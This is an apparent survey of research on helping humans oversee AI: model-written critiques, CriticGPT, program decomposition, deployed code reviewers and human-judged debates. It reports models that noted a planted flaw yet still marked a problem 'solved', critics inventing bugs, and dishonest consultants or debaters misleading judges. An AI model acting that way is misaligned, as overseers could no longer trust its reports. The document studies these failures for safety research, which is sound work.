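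Discussing this gap in an Alignment Forum post, also titled *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team suggests that the clearest test would be whether critiques help people reach verdicts closer to those of careful readers of the text, in the same time or less. The colleague calls the paper probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI outputs in a realistic setting, but "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach would work for alignment in practice. That seems right. The test with planted flaws shows that critiques can direct attention to real errors, but every summary in it was flawed, so it doesn't measure how often critiques make people reject good work.

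### Why a model can see errors it made

Saunders and colleagues argue that a model may make errors it can recognise, because recognising an error is easier than avoiding one.

How well models can critique answers depends on the kind of error. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM-2 models judge their own answers. One question asked for the price per razor when packs of four cost $4, a second pack is free and the buyer has a $2 coupon. The model included the cost of both packs and got 75 cents. Its review of the answer accounted for the free pack and corrected the price to 25 cents.

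On school mathematics, larger models were better at this kind of self-checking. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, models of every size did about as well as random guessing. Luo and colleagues suggest that most of the mathematical errors were slips, which a second look can catch, whereas the other errors came from false information in the model that was still there when it checked. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but the distinction still matters for non-experts, because a person who lacks the relevant fact can't correct a falsehood that the writer and the critic share. Critiques were also less accurate when the model was uncertain of the answer, which is when an evaluator most needs them.

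Solving a problem and checking a solution take somewhat different skills. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes a tutor built on GPT-4 that failed to solve a problem but correctly judged a worked solution to it. On another problem, the tutor reached the right answer but said the first error in someone else's solution was at step 5, when it was at step 2.

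For oversight, it matters most whether models' self-critique improves as quickly as the work it has to check. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different strength. Labellers found no flaws in over 30% of the strongest model's summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's. The flaws in the stronger models' summaries were also harder for a given critic to describe. If models learned to write summaries with subtle flaws faster than they learned to describe those flaws, critiques would become less useful as models improved.

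On summaries, by contrast, stronger models gave helpful critiques of a larger share of their own flawed summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. They could also use critiques to improve their summaries, which the small models could not. However, critiques worked better than simply asking for a better summary only when the model wrote several critiques and picked the one it scored as most helpful. That advantage may disappear when both methods get the same computing power.

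Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the favourable trend was fundamental. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and logic puzzles. Even the best critic in their 2022 study wrote helpful critiques much less often than people did. They had trained their models only to imitate people and did not know whether the trend would survive reinforcement learning. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) later used reinforcement learning to train critics for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*.

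### Telling that an answer is flawed and saying why

A critic can help an evaluator only with flaws it can put into words. To find out how much it leaves unsaid, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities by asking how good an answer each one could secure:

- Generation (G): the model writes one answer.
- Discrimination (D): the model writes two answers and keeps the one that its flaw score favours.
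- Critique (C): the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and a person keeps the answer with the less damaging critique. A critique that the person considers invalid does no damage.

The gap between two abilities is the difference in the quality of the resulting answers. In an invented example, a model answers half of all questions correctly, so G is 50%. If it writes two independent answers to each question, both are right 25% of the time, both are wrong 25% of the time, and exactly one is right 50% of the time. The choice between them matters only when exactly one is right. If choosing by the flaw score gives the right answer in 90% of those cases, D is 25% + 50% × 0.9 = 70%. If critiques lead the person to the right answer in 70% of them, C is 25% + 50% × 0.7 = 60%. The generator-discriminator gap is then 20 percentage points and the generator-critique gap is 10. The critique-discriminator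 gap, also 10 points, measures what the model can detect but cannot convey to a person.

One sample from the experiment gives an example of such a failure. In the passage, soldiers take away the father of a girl called Yafa in the winter of 1990. Asked what happened to Yafa that winter, the model wrote that she was afraid the soldiers would take her candy. The labeller used only one of the model's critiques, "The answer is incorrect," and had to add that the soldiers took her father and that she could not give him his gloves in time. Because the critique gave no details, a non-expert who could not look up the answer would have had nothing to check.

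People have similar gaps. They can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but struggle to explain why a particular photograph does not show a dog. A model may also detect that a summary is flawed without identifying the flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the flaw score could reflect a labeller's writing style, which would predict flaws if that labeller's summaries usually have problems.

On summaries, models did better at discrimination than at critique, and the gap stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. Among the artificial tasks, discrimination also did better on logic puzzles, but critique did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. The measure favours critique, because the model can propose a flaw it is unsure about, and a person or an answer key then decides whether the flaw is real. Showing people eight critiques of each summary improved the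 results, though apparently not to the level of the flaw score. Overall, the researchers found no clear trend of critique catching up with discrimination.

The result for summaries depends on labellers' judgement, and the first experiment showed that labellers overlook many flaws. A separate test avoided this problem by using pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading, where the researchers knew which was which. The flaw score identified the honest summary more reliably than the best critique's helpfulness score did, however many critiques the model wrote.

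If a developer trained on the flaw score directly, nobody could check whether the score was right, and the labels behind it would contain the labellers' mistakes. Training on critiques lets a person check, but it misses flaws the model can't explain. In a part of the paper they call highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues warn that people would then reward bad answers with such flaws.

### Finding flaws in expert-level work

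Labellers can check a summary against its passage, but they have no such reference for reasoning in a specialised field, so testing critiques of that reasoning requires experts to mark where each error lies. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), whose group also ran the confirmation-bias experiments, built a collection of solutions marked in this way, *FindTheFlaws*. They gave models long solutions to difficult questions and asked which solutions were flawed and what the error was. Another model then compared the explanations with the experts' notes.

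The table shows the best result on each task among eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model passes flawed work or rejects correct work.

| Material | Correct or flawed (F1) | Named the error | Comparison for naming the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 81.9% | 84.6% (majority of three clinicians) |
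| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| Arguments about code | 0.97 | 76.8% | 59.6% (human experts) |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 86.6% | 86.7% (one expert) |

By 2025, the best models could name most errors in expert-level work, and on some material they did so more often than the human experts did. However, several clinicians working together might have done much better on the medical questions than one did. Science and mathematics had no human comparison, so the researchers gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. In science, this raised agreement with the experts from 69.1% to 78.5%, which suggests that models were missing errors they could have identified with better information. The remaining disagreement may partly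 reflect uncertainty about which step counts as the first error.

On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at separating correct from flawed solutions, but much worse at naming the error. Saunders and colleagues measured a similar gap between detecting flaws and explaining them, though here the gap varied between models. An evaluator who chose an assistant only for how well it detects flawed solutions could end up with one that misidentifies the errors.

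The hardest cases were arguments about code that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the error in 40.1% of them and the human experts in 26.4%. The experts agreed so little with one another that some cases may have been ambiguous. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that giving a monitor the reference answer did not make it better at finding mistakes in reasoning that ended correctly. Many of these mistakes are harmless, though. Of 24 such pieces of reasoning in that study, only two lacked a sound argument for their conclusion. In the rest, the model had corrected the error or abandoned that line of thought, or the error did not affect the answer.

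Newer models are considerably better at noticing flaws. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each made physically impossible by changing one detail. In one problem, a gauge shows that the end of a beam has moved down, although the other figures imply that it lifts off its support. The prompt did not mention that a problem might be flawed, and each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30. One model rejected problems only because they were hard to compute by hand. Of the other models' 279 rejections, 275 named the planted flaw.

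Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but in 11 of them the model solved a corrected version of the problem and still reported the original as "solved". An evaluator who read only the reported status would have missed the flaw in all 12 cases. AI raters judged whether a reply mentioned the flaw. The errors were also in the questions rather than in the models' own work, and it may be easier for a model to criticise someone else's mistake than its own.

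Other studies find similar disconnects. In *CausalT5k* (2026), five models recognised between 77% and 91% of flaws in causal reasoning, but in about half of all cases they named the flaw and then gave an answer that did not take it into account. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning, and it sometimes gave the right final answer without mentioning the mistake. That helps someone who needs only the answer, but an evaluator reading the reasoning gets no warning that part of it is wrong.

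Asking models more directly for flaws can help them reject impossible problems. Yang and Wang retested four models from one provider, this time letting them mark a problem as "flawed" and asking them to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

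## Code judged and repaired with model help

Code should allow a firmer check on assisted evaluators than summaries do, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. But most studies of assisted code review have counted the bugs people listed or the comments they acted on. Two experiments with competition programming problems scored people against tests. In one, critiques did not significantly help programmers pick the correct program. In the other, weaker programmers repaired about twice as many faulty programs after a model had divided the code into parts.

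### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT from GPT-4 in 2024. It reads a question and a program written to answer it, then quotes passages of the code and comments on each. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens files only if they are in the folder "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name, which could be "/safedir2", would pass the check. It also criticised the function for opening files only for reading, although the question did not require anything more.

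Saunders and colleagues had trained their critic to imitate people. McAleese and colleagues used RLHF, which requires raters to compare critiques, and raters may be unable to do that well. They may not know whether an obscure claim about a program is true, or notice that a critique has missed something worse. The researchers therefore made sure that each rater knew about at least one bug in most of the programs:

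1. A contractor edited a model-written program to add subtle bugs, and described each one as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor checked the bugs against an existing critic, which was supposed to miss each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The contractor rated three model-written critiques and their own description of the bugs. They judged whether each critique included the planted bugs, missed anything serious, or contained trivial or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
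4. The researchers used the overall ratings to train a reward model and then the critic.

Contractors agreed with one another more often when they were looking for a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, though GPT-4 scored that comparison. The researchers estimate from a rough extrapolation that an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much initial training compute to catch as many planted bugs as the trained critic.

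### Comparison with paid reviewers

The human reviewers were programmers from the group of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience in Python. They could run the code and look things up in manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Some still lacked knowledge that a task needed, such as how a particular library works. McAleese and colleagues think this was the second most important reason people did worse than the models, after their shorter reviews and ahead of the difficulty of finding some bugs.

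On programs with planted bugs, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the paid reviewers did, and contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The lead was smaller on bugs that ChatGPT had made, where contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique in 63% of comparisons. These natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, and they came from answers that a rater had already marked down for a clear fault.

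Neither set shows how well a critic finds natural errors that people miss, which matters most for oversight. The closest evidence comes from ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". The researchers ran CriticGPT on many of them and asked contractors to look again wherever it flagged a problem. The contractors agreed in 24% of those cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out, though picking out answers that deserve a second look is itself useful. Contractors can also agree with a critique that is wrong.

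The critics could also describe some bugs missed by simpler classifiers, which the researchers had trained to detect whether someone had altered a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Saunders and colleagues had found the opposite problem with summaries, where models detected flaws that they could not explain.

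### Missed bugs and invented bugs

CriticGPT raised trivial complaints and invented bugs much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the rate was "still quite high".

One difficulty is that a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. This is a trade-off between recall, the share of real bugs that a critic finds, and precision, the share of its claims that are true. A critic that flags every line has perfect recall but is useless, while one that comments only when it is certain will miss many bugs.

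The researchers used a search method to choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the critic. The method makes the critic start a new quotation from the program, so that it has to find something to comment on. It generates four versions of the critique and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then extends each of those with four further versions, and repeats this until there have been four rounds. That produces 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, from which the method selects the one with the highest value of:

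reward-model score + *λ* × number of quoted passages

The researchers set *λ*, which determines how much the method favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward-model score of 1.0, while another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With *λ* = 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the method selects the shorter critique. With *λ* = 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it selects the longer one. Across the four settings the researchers tried, critiques averaged two to five comments.

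Without this search, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less thorough. This was partly because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. The version of ChatGPT in that comparison had also received more training.

Nobody knew which setting would produce the best training data. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect ratings and train a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive.

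### What the programmers added

In the team condition, contractors received a review that already contained CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, but less often added new ones. The resulting reviews were much more thorough than those people wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer trivial and invented problems than CriticGPT's reviews, though more than unassisted people's. At a given rate of false claims, the teams were more thorough than CriticGPT at any setting.

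People therefore helped mainly by removing bad comments, seemingly without losing many good ones. But raters did not clearly value the teams' reviews more than the critic's. They preferred the critic's reviews to unassisted human reviews in 62.8% of comparisons, and the teams' reviews to unassisted ones in 60.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

These results concern the quality of written reviews. McAleese and colleagues assumed that better reviews would lead to better training labels, and they tested people's verdicts directly in only one setting. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition programming problem was correct, without running either. One solution had passed the problem's tests and the other had failed. Giving the contractors critiques of both solutions did not significantly change their accuracy.

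The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task. They had to generate many attempts to find passing solutions to problems hard enough to challenge people, but the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. The critic was also an early version that did not use the search method. The result is therefore weak evidence about today's much stronger critics. As in the 2022 experiment on summaries, people in the 2024 work reported more flaws with help, but nobody showed that their verdicts were more accurate.

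### Dividing programs into parts

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, tested a form of help that, unlike a critique, does not require the model to know what is wrong with a program. GPT-4 wrote a program that failed some of its tests, then rewrote it as several smaller functions, each with a description of its purpose. The rewrite was not meant to fix anything, and the researchers checked that it gave the same outputs on the tests as the original. In one example, the new version had separate functions for two special cases, which led people to notice a third that the program had left out.

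Some ways of dividing a program are more useful than others. Wen and colleagues measured this by giving people divided programs to repair and tracking their progress. If *A* is the divided program and *A*(*t*) is the version a person has after working on it for time *t*, its assistive value is:

*η*(*A*) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(*A*(*t*)) d*t*

Here eval is the share of tests that the program passes, and *T* is the time allowed. The value is the area under a graph of eval over time, so it is higher when people repair more of the program or repair it sooner. Suppose a program passes 20% of its tests at first and people have 30 minutes. If someone repairs it completely after 10 minutes, the value is 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 1 = 22. If it takes them 25 minutes, the value is 25 × 0.2 + 5 × 1 = 10.

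After each repair, people wrote down how the division had helped or hindered them. The researchers chose five pairs of programs in which one division had worked much better than the other and people's comments explained why. They put these examples in GPT-4's prompt and asked it to criticise a first attempt at dividing a new program, improve that attempt, and choose the best of several results.

People were poor judges of what would help them. When three programmers voted on which of two divisions of a program would be easier to repair, without trying either, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 with the examples was right 78.1% of the time. A simple rule that turned every loop and if-statement into its own function produced the most parts and the least complicated code, but did not help people much. An assistant's designers should therefore measure how well people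 work with it rather than rely on what people say they would like.

### Did the non-experts match experts?

The participants were 30 Python programmers, mostly college students. Eleven were experts who could solve the hardest class of problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and six of these had won medals in national or international programming olympiads. The other 19 could solve problems of medium difficulty but rarely hard ones. The test used 30 competition problems on which GPT-4's program had failed.

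| Programs that passed every test after repair | Original program | Divided program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

The non-experts also worked faster with the divided programs, reaching an average of 68% of tests passed in 12 minutes, compared with 40 minutes with the originals. Easy problems benefited very little, and most of the gain came from hard ones.

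GPT-4 had failed on every problem, so anyone who returned its programs unchanged would have scored zero. The non-experts' accuracy here is therefore the rate at which they corrected its programs. That rate more than doubled, which copying the model cannot explain. GPT-4 also could not do the same work alone. When it tried to repair its own programs after dividing them, on larger sets of problems from the same two sources, only 21.7% and 12.5% of the results passed every test.

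The study gives good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that assisted non-experts matched unassisted experts. On 30 problems, the percentages correspond to 19 programs for the assisted non-experts and 17 for the unassisted experts. Treated as independent samples, these results mean the true difference could be anywhere from about 18 percentage points in the experts' favour to 31 in the non-experts' favour. Thirty problems are therefore too few to show that the two groups were equally good.

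The experts gained the same 33.3 points from the divided programs, so their lead was unchanged when both groups had this help. An organisation that can hire either group would still get considerably better repairs from the experts.

Unlike most evaluators, participants also did not have to decide for themselves whether the code was correct, because they could submit it whenever they liked and stop once it passed all the hidden tests. Every program contained errors, so the experiment could not show whether dividing a correct program leads people to find fault with it. It measured how well people find and fix known failures, which is easier to supervise than work that has no tests.

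Wen and colleagues point out that the non-experts were more skilled than novice programmers, and leave novices and non-programmers to future work. They also did not test programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook. The reported times are hard to interpret because the instructions set a limit of 30 minutes per problem, but non-experts reportedly spent at least 74 minutes on repairs.

### Requirements chosen one at a time

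People who cannot read code can still say what they want a program to do. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried to collect these preferences before the model starts work. The user makes a short request, such as a website for sharing recipes. The model then draws up a tree of topics that runs from broad subjects, such as user experience, down to specific decisions. For each specific decision, it asks a few questions, which the user can answer by choosing or ranking options, or by saying they don't care or don't know. The model records the preferences, uses them to revise the rest of the tree, and finally writes a requirements document for the software.

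To score the document, the researchers needed to know what the user wanted. They had language models write detailed requirements for existing websites, treated these as the user's hidden intention, and broke them into items. A document's score was the share of those items it satisfied, as judged by another language model.

Most of the results come from simulated users. The language model DeepSeek-R1 simulated the non-expert in 37 cases, and its prompt contained the hidden requirements.

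| Score with simulated users | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's coding tool, no questions | 0.481 | 0.597 | 0.464 |
| Free conversation | 0.503 | 0.565 | 0.359 |
| Tree of choices | 0.670 | 0.618 | 0.554 |

The tree gave the best overall score with all three models. The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, compares the tree with free conversation on Gemini, where free conversation did worse than asking nothing. The tree's improvement over Google's coding tool was about 19%, and with Claude the tree beat the coding tool by only about 4%.

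The human experiment had one participant, a hired non-expert who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. Scores rose as the participant answered more questions. But the participant had been given the requirements to work from, and the reported result compares earlier and later stages of the same conversations. It does not show whether the participant would have done as well in a free conversation, or whether other people would get similar results.

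The simulated users are only a rough substitute for real non-experts. In a check on 272 questions, two human annotators gave the same answer 72.2% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 matched human answers 67.7% of the time, which is reasonably close. But the annotators also had the full requirements in front of them. A real non-expert often has no full set of requirements, written or mental, and may not know what they want until they see a finished product.

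Another difficulty appeared in one of the real conversations, where the task was to design a tool that detects when a website is slow. The model asked how sensitive the alerts should be, how to define "slow" and which regions to cover. The person replied "recommended" to the first two questions and chose global coverage for the third. The recommended definition of "slow" was to let the system choose. Because the person deferred to the model on two of the three questions, it isn't clear how much supervision the answers contained. The final document covered many of the intended features but omitted two ways of using the tool that technical staff would need.

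Zhou and colleagues claim that their method lets non-experts produce "expert-level" documents. The scores do not establish this, because the method was compared with other ways of using the models, not with an expert answering the same questions. The highest average was only about two thirds of the requirements satisfied. The method also does not assess whether the model then writes correct code. The researchers warn that the method could amplify an early misunderstanding, and say it is not intended for safety-critical work.

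### Code reviewers in daily use

Since 2025, AI companies have used model reviewers on real software. The reviewer usually comments on a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues check before accepting. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding models. They write that CriticGPT influenced their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. CriticGPT read one short piece of code, whereas the new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. Giving GPT-5 these abilities helped it find more critical problems with fewer false alarms, so better tools can improve both sides of that trade-off.

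OpenAI still had to decide how cautious the reviewer should be, and it accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will stop using a safeguard that is slow or noisy, however good it is in theory. They want comments for which this quantity is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would cause 60 minutes of work later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another 5 minutes. If half of such comments are correct, each saves 0.5 × 60 − 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 17.5 minutes on average. If only a fifth are correct, each loses 2 minutes on average. But if the bug would cause 600 minutes of work, each comment saves an average of 106 minutes even when only a fifth are correct. Precision therefore matters more for minor problems, while many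 more false alarms are acceptable when a missed bug would be disastrous.

OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code, setting automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible. False alarms matter less in training because no person has to read them. This partly answers the question McAleese and colleagues left open, since the right balance depends on whether a person or a training program receives the criticism.

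The companies mostly judge their reviewers by what developers do with the comments. At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of them. Uber reports that developers addressed 65% of its reviewer's comments in the same set of changes. GitHub tracks developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and whether they resolve a flagged problem before accepting the change, according to its *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

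These figures are only a rough guide to precision. A busy author may ignore a correct comment, and an author who trusts the reviewer may act on a wrong one. At OpenAI, authors often use Codex, the company's coding model, to help make the change, so the same model family may write the code, criticise it and correct it.

OpenAI has looked for signs that its code reviewer is worse at judging code written by the same underlying model. The reviewer's comments led to a change 46% of the time on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of the time on pull requests written by people, rates that OpenAI considers similar. A second test was more concerning. When researchers reduced the computation the reviewer could use, its ability to find known problems fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. That test included only problems that people had already confirmed, so it could not measure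 errors that both the model and human reviewers tend to miss.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports even higher precision. Several copies of the model look for bugs in parallel, and a further step tries to verify each finding before anyone sees it. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though the true error rate could be higher because engineers may leave doubtful findings unmarked. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case, the model found that a one-line change would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said they would not have noticed the problem.

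High precision also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a retrospective analysis in which Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had all got past the checks in use at the time, so catching a third of them would be an improvement. The other two thirds would still have reached users, and a developer who reads a review with no complaints cannot tell whether the code contains a bug the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk for this reason, although they also report fewer accepted changes that later needed bug fixes. Anthropic leaves the decision to approve a change to people.

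These reports do not compare the accuracy of human reviewers with and without the tool, but one controlled trial measured how long their reviews took. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that reads a reviewer's comment and proposes a change to the code. In the trial, reviews took over 5% longer when reviewers could see these proposals. Meta then showed the proposals only to the engineers who wrote the code, not to the reviewers judging it, and the delay disappeared.

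## Human judges of debates between models

A non-expert reading a single critic's comments may not notice when the critic invents a flaw or overlooks one. Debate adds a second model that has a reason to object. In the experiments so far, people without access to a story chose the right answer to a question about it much more often after a debate than after hearing from one advocate. Gains were smaller when the debate was about facts in the outside world. The one attempt to test judges who lacked a skill failed because the models were too bad at defending wrong answers.

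### Why opposed advocates might help

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, describes debate as a game. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides who has won. One side's win is the other's loss, so each debater gains by exposing whatever is false or misleading in its opponent's case. The judge need not know the subject but must be able to tell whether an objection succeeds.

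The debate game was meant for training. A model that has learned to expect an opponent should avoid answers that an opponent could refute, so a developer could later use its first answer without holding a debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false account consistent with itself and with the evidence, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency. Debate could still fail because of obfuscated arguments, in which neither side knows which of many sub-claims is false, or because honesty requires too much computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original theory assumed an honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do on a large problem. They designed new rules under which an honest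 debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that can carry out exponentially more. The judge can also side with the better writer or with whoever confirms what the judge already thought.

Experiments with human judges test only part of the case for debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four things a developer would have to establish: that the model has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that the model will stay honest in use, and that its occasional errors will be tolerable. The experiments mainly test the second, because winning debates doesn't indicate honesty if people can't identify the honest side.

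### Short exchanges with the text at hand

Early experiments used human debaters because the models of the time argued poorly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used questions from QuALITY, the reading test in the first sandwiching experiment. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, supporting their argument with one to three short excerpts. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

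The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with each story. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the excerpts, and the story with the excerpts and the arguments. They were most accurate with the excerpts and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. Workers who said they had read the arguments did no better than those who said they had ignored them.

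These arguments did not respond to each other, and rebuttal is supposed to be what makes debate work. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired ten writers to add a rebuttal to each argument. The judges were the better half of 32 freelancers, and they had five minutes per judgement. With the story and excerpts alone, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. With arguments and rebuttals, they got 72.2% right and 20.7% wrong. When the researchers changed the scoring to discourage guessing, about 83% of the answers people gave were right in both conditions. None of these differences was significant.

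In one question, the judge has to decide whether an alien ship that must deliver its passengers unharmed is taking them to its masters or to bounty hunters. The debater arguing for bounty hunters quoted a line about the ship's "masters" and inferred that they were bounty hunters. The other debater replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge without the story could not check this directly, but could reason that the first debater, who had the story, would have quoted any such mention. A judge with five minutes to look through the story has less need of this inference, which may be one reason the arguments added so little.

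The writers still contributed something despite the null results, because the excerpts they chose helped even though the argument built on them did not.

### Judges who could not read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave judges no access to the story. It again used QuALITY questions with two possible answers. Because the stories were fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

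The 19 participants took turns as judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student. The debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then alternated. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to end the debate.

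In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge questioned one expert, whom the researchers had assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge saw the same amount of text per round in both conditions.

Some sessions used GPT-4 in place of the human experts, which gave four results:

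| Judge accuracy | Human experts | GPT-4 as expert |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% |

The ten-point difference with human experts was statistically significant, though only just (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues estimate that even someone who knew the story would agree with the answer key only about 92.5% of the time, so judges of human debates came fairly close to that rate. The comparison was not fully controlled, because debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, and the mix of participants changed in between.

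The scoring rule shows another side of the results. A judge who gave probability *p* to the correct answer and chose to continue *t* times scored:

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

A judge who immediately says 50% scores −1. A judge who continues twice and then gives the right answer 80% scores about −0.42, but if the 80% is on the wrong answer, the score is about −2.42. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. The averages in the three other conditions ran from −1.16 to −1.24, so those judges would have scored better by saying 50% at the start. They were right most of the time, but the penalties for extra rounds and confident mistakes outweighed the gains from correct answers. In all four conditions, judges were overconfident when they claimed to be at least 90% sure.

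Judges made mistakes for different reasons in consultancy and debate. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the mistaken verdicts the honest debater had not used it well. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to reply.

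GPT-4 was a poor test of debate because it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, because its weak arguments for wrong answers gave the right answer away. GPT-4 also often repeated quotations it had already given, so a second copy arguing against it in a debate had little to expose.

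### Model debaters and the effect of persuasion

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got models to debate better. In their human trials, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and another model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge, a method called best-of-16. Each debate had three rounds and up to 900 words in total, with both sides writing at the same time. Software checked every quotation against the story, and the judges knew to trust only verified ones.

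The researchers recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept 21 after training, based on how well they explained their verdicts and agreed with one another, not on their accuracy. Judges never saw the stories. They answered 60% of questions correctly with no help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. People who could read the stories had scored 89% on a broader set of QuALITY questions. Khan and colleagues expected such readers to score higher on the clearer questions used in this study, so the judges came close to the expert reference but may not have matched it.

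Letting judges question the debaters did not change accuracy, although it let the judges steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. Judges were more often right when they were confident. In debates without questions, they were at least 75% sure of 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. A developer could use the confident verdicts and send the rest elsewhere. This would have worked badly in the 2022 chat experiment, where participants were overconfident in their votes.

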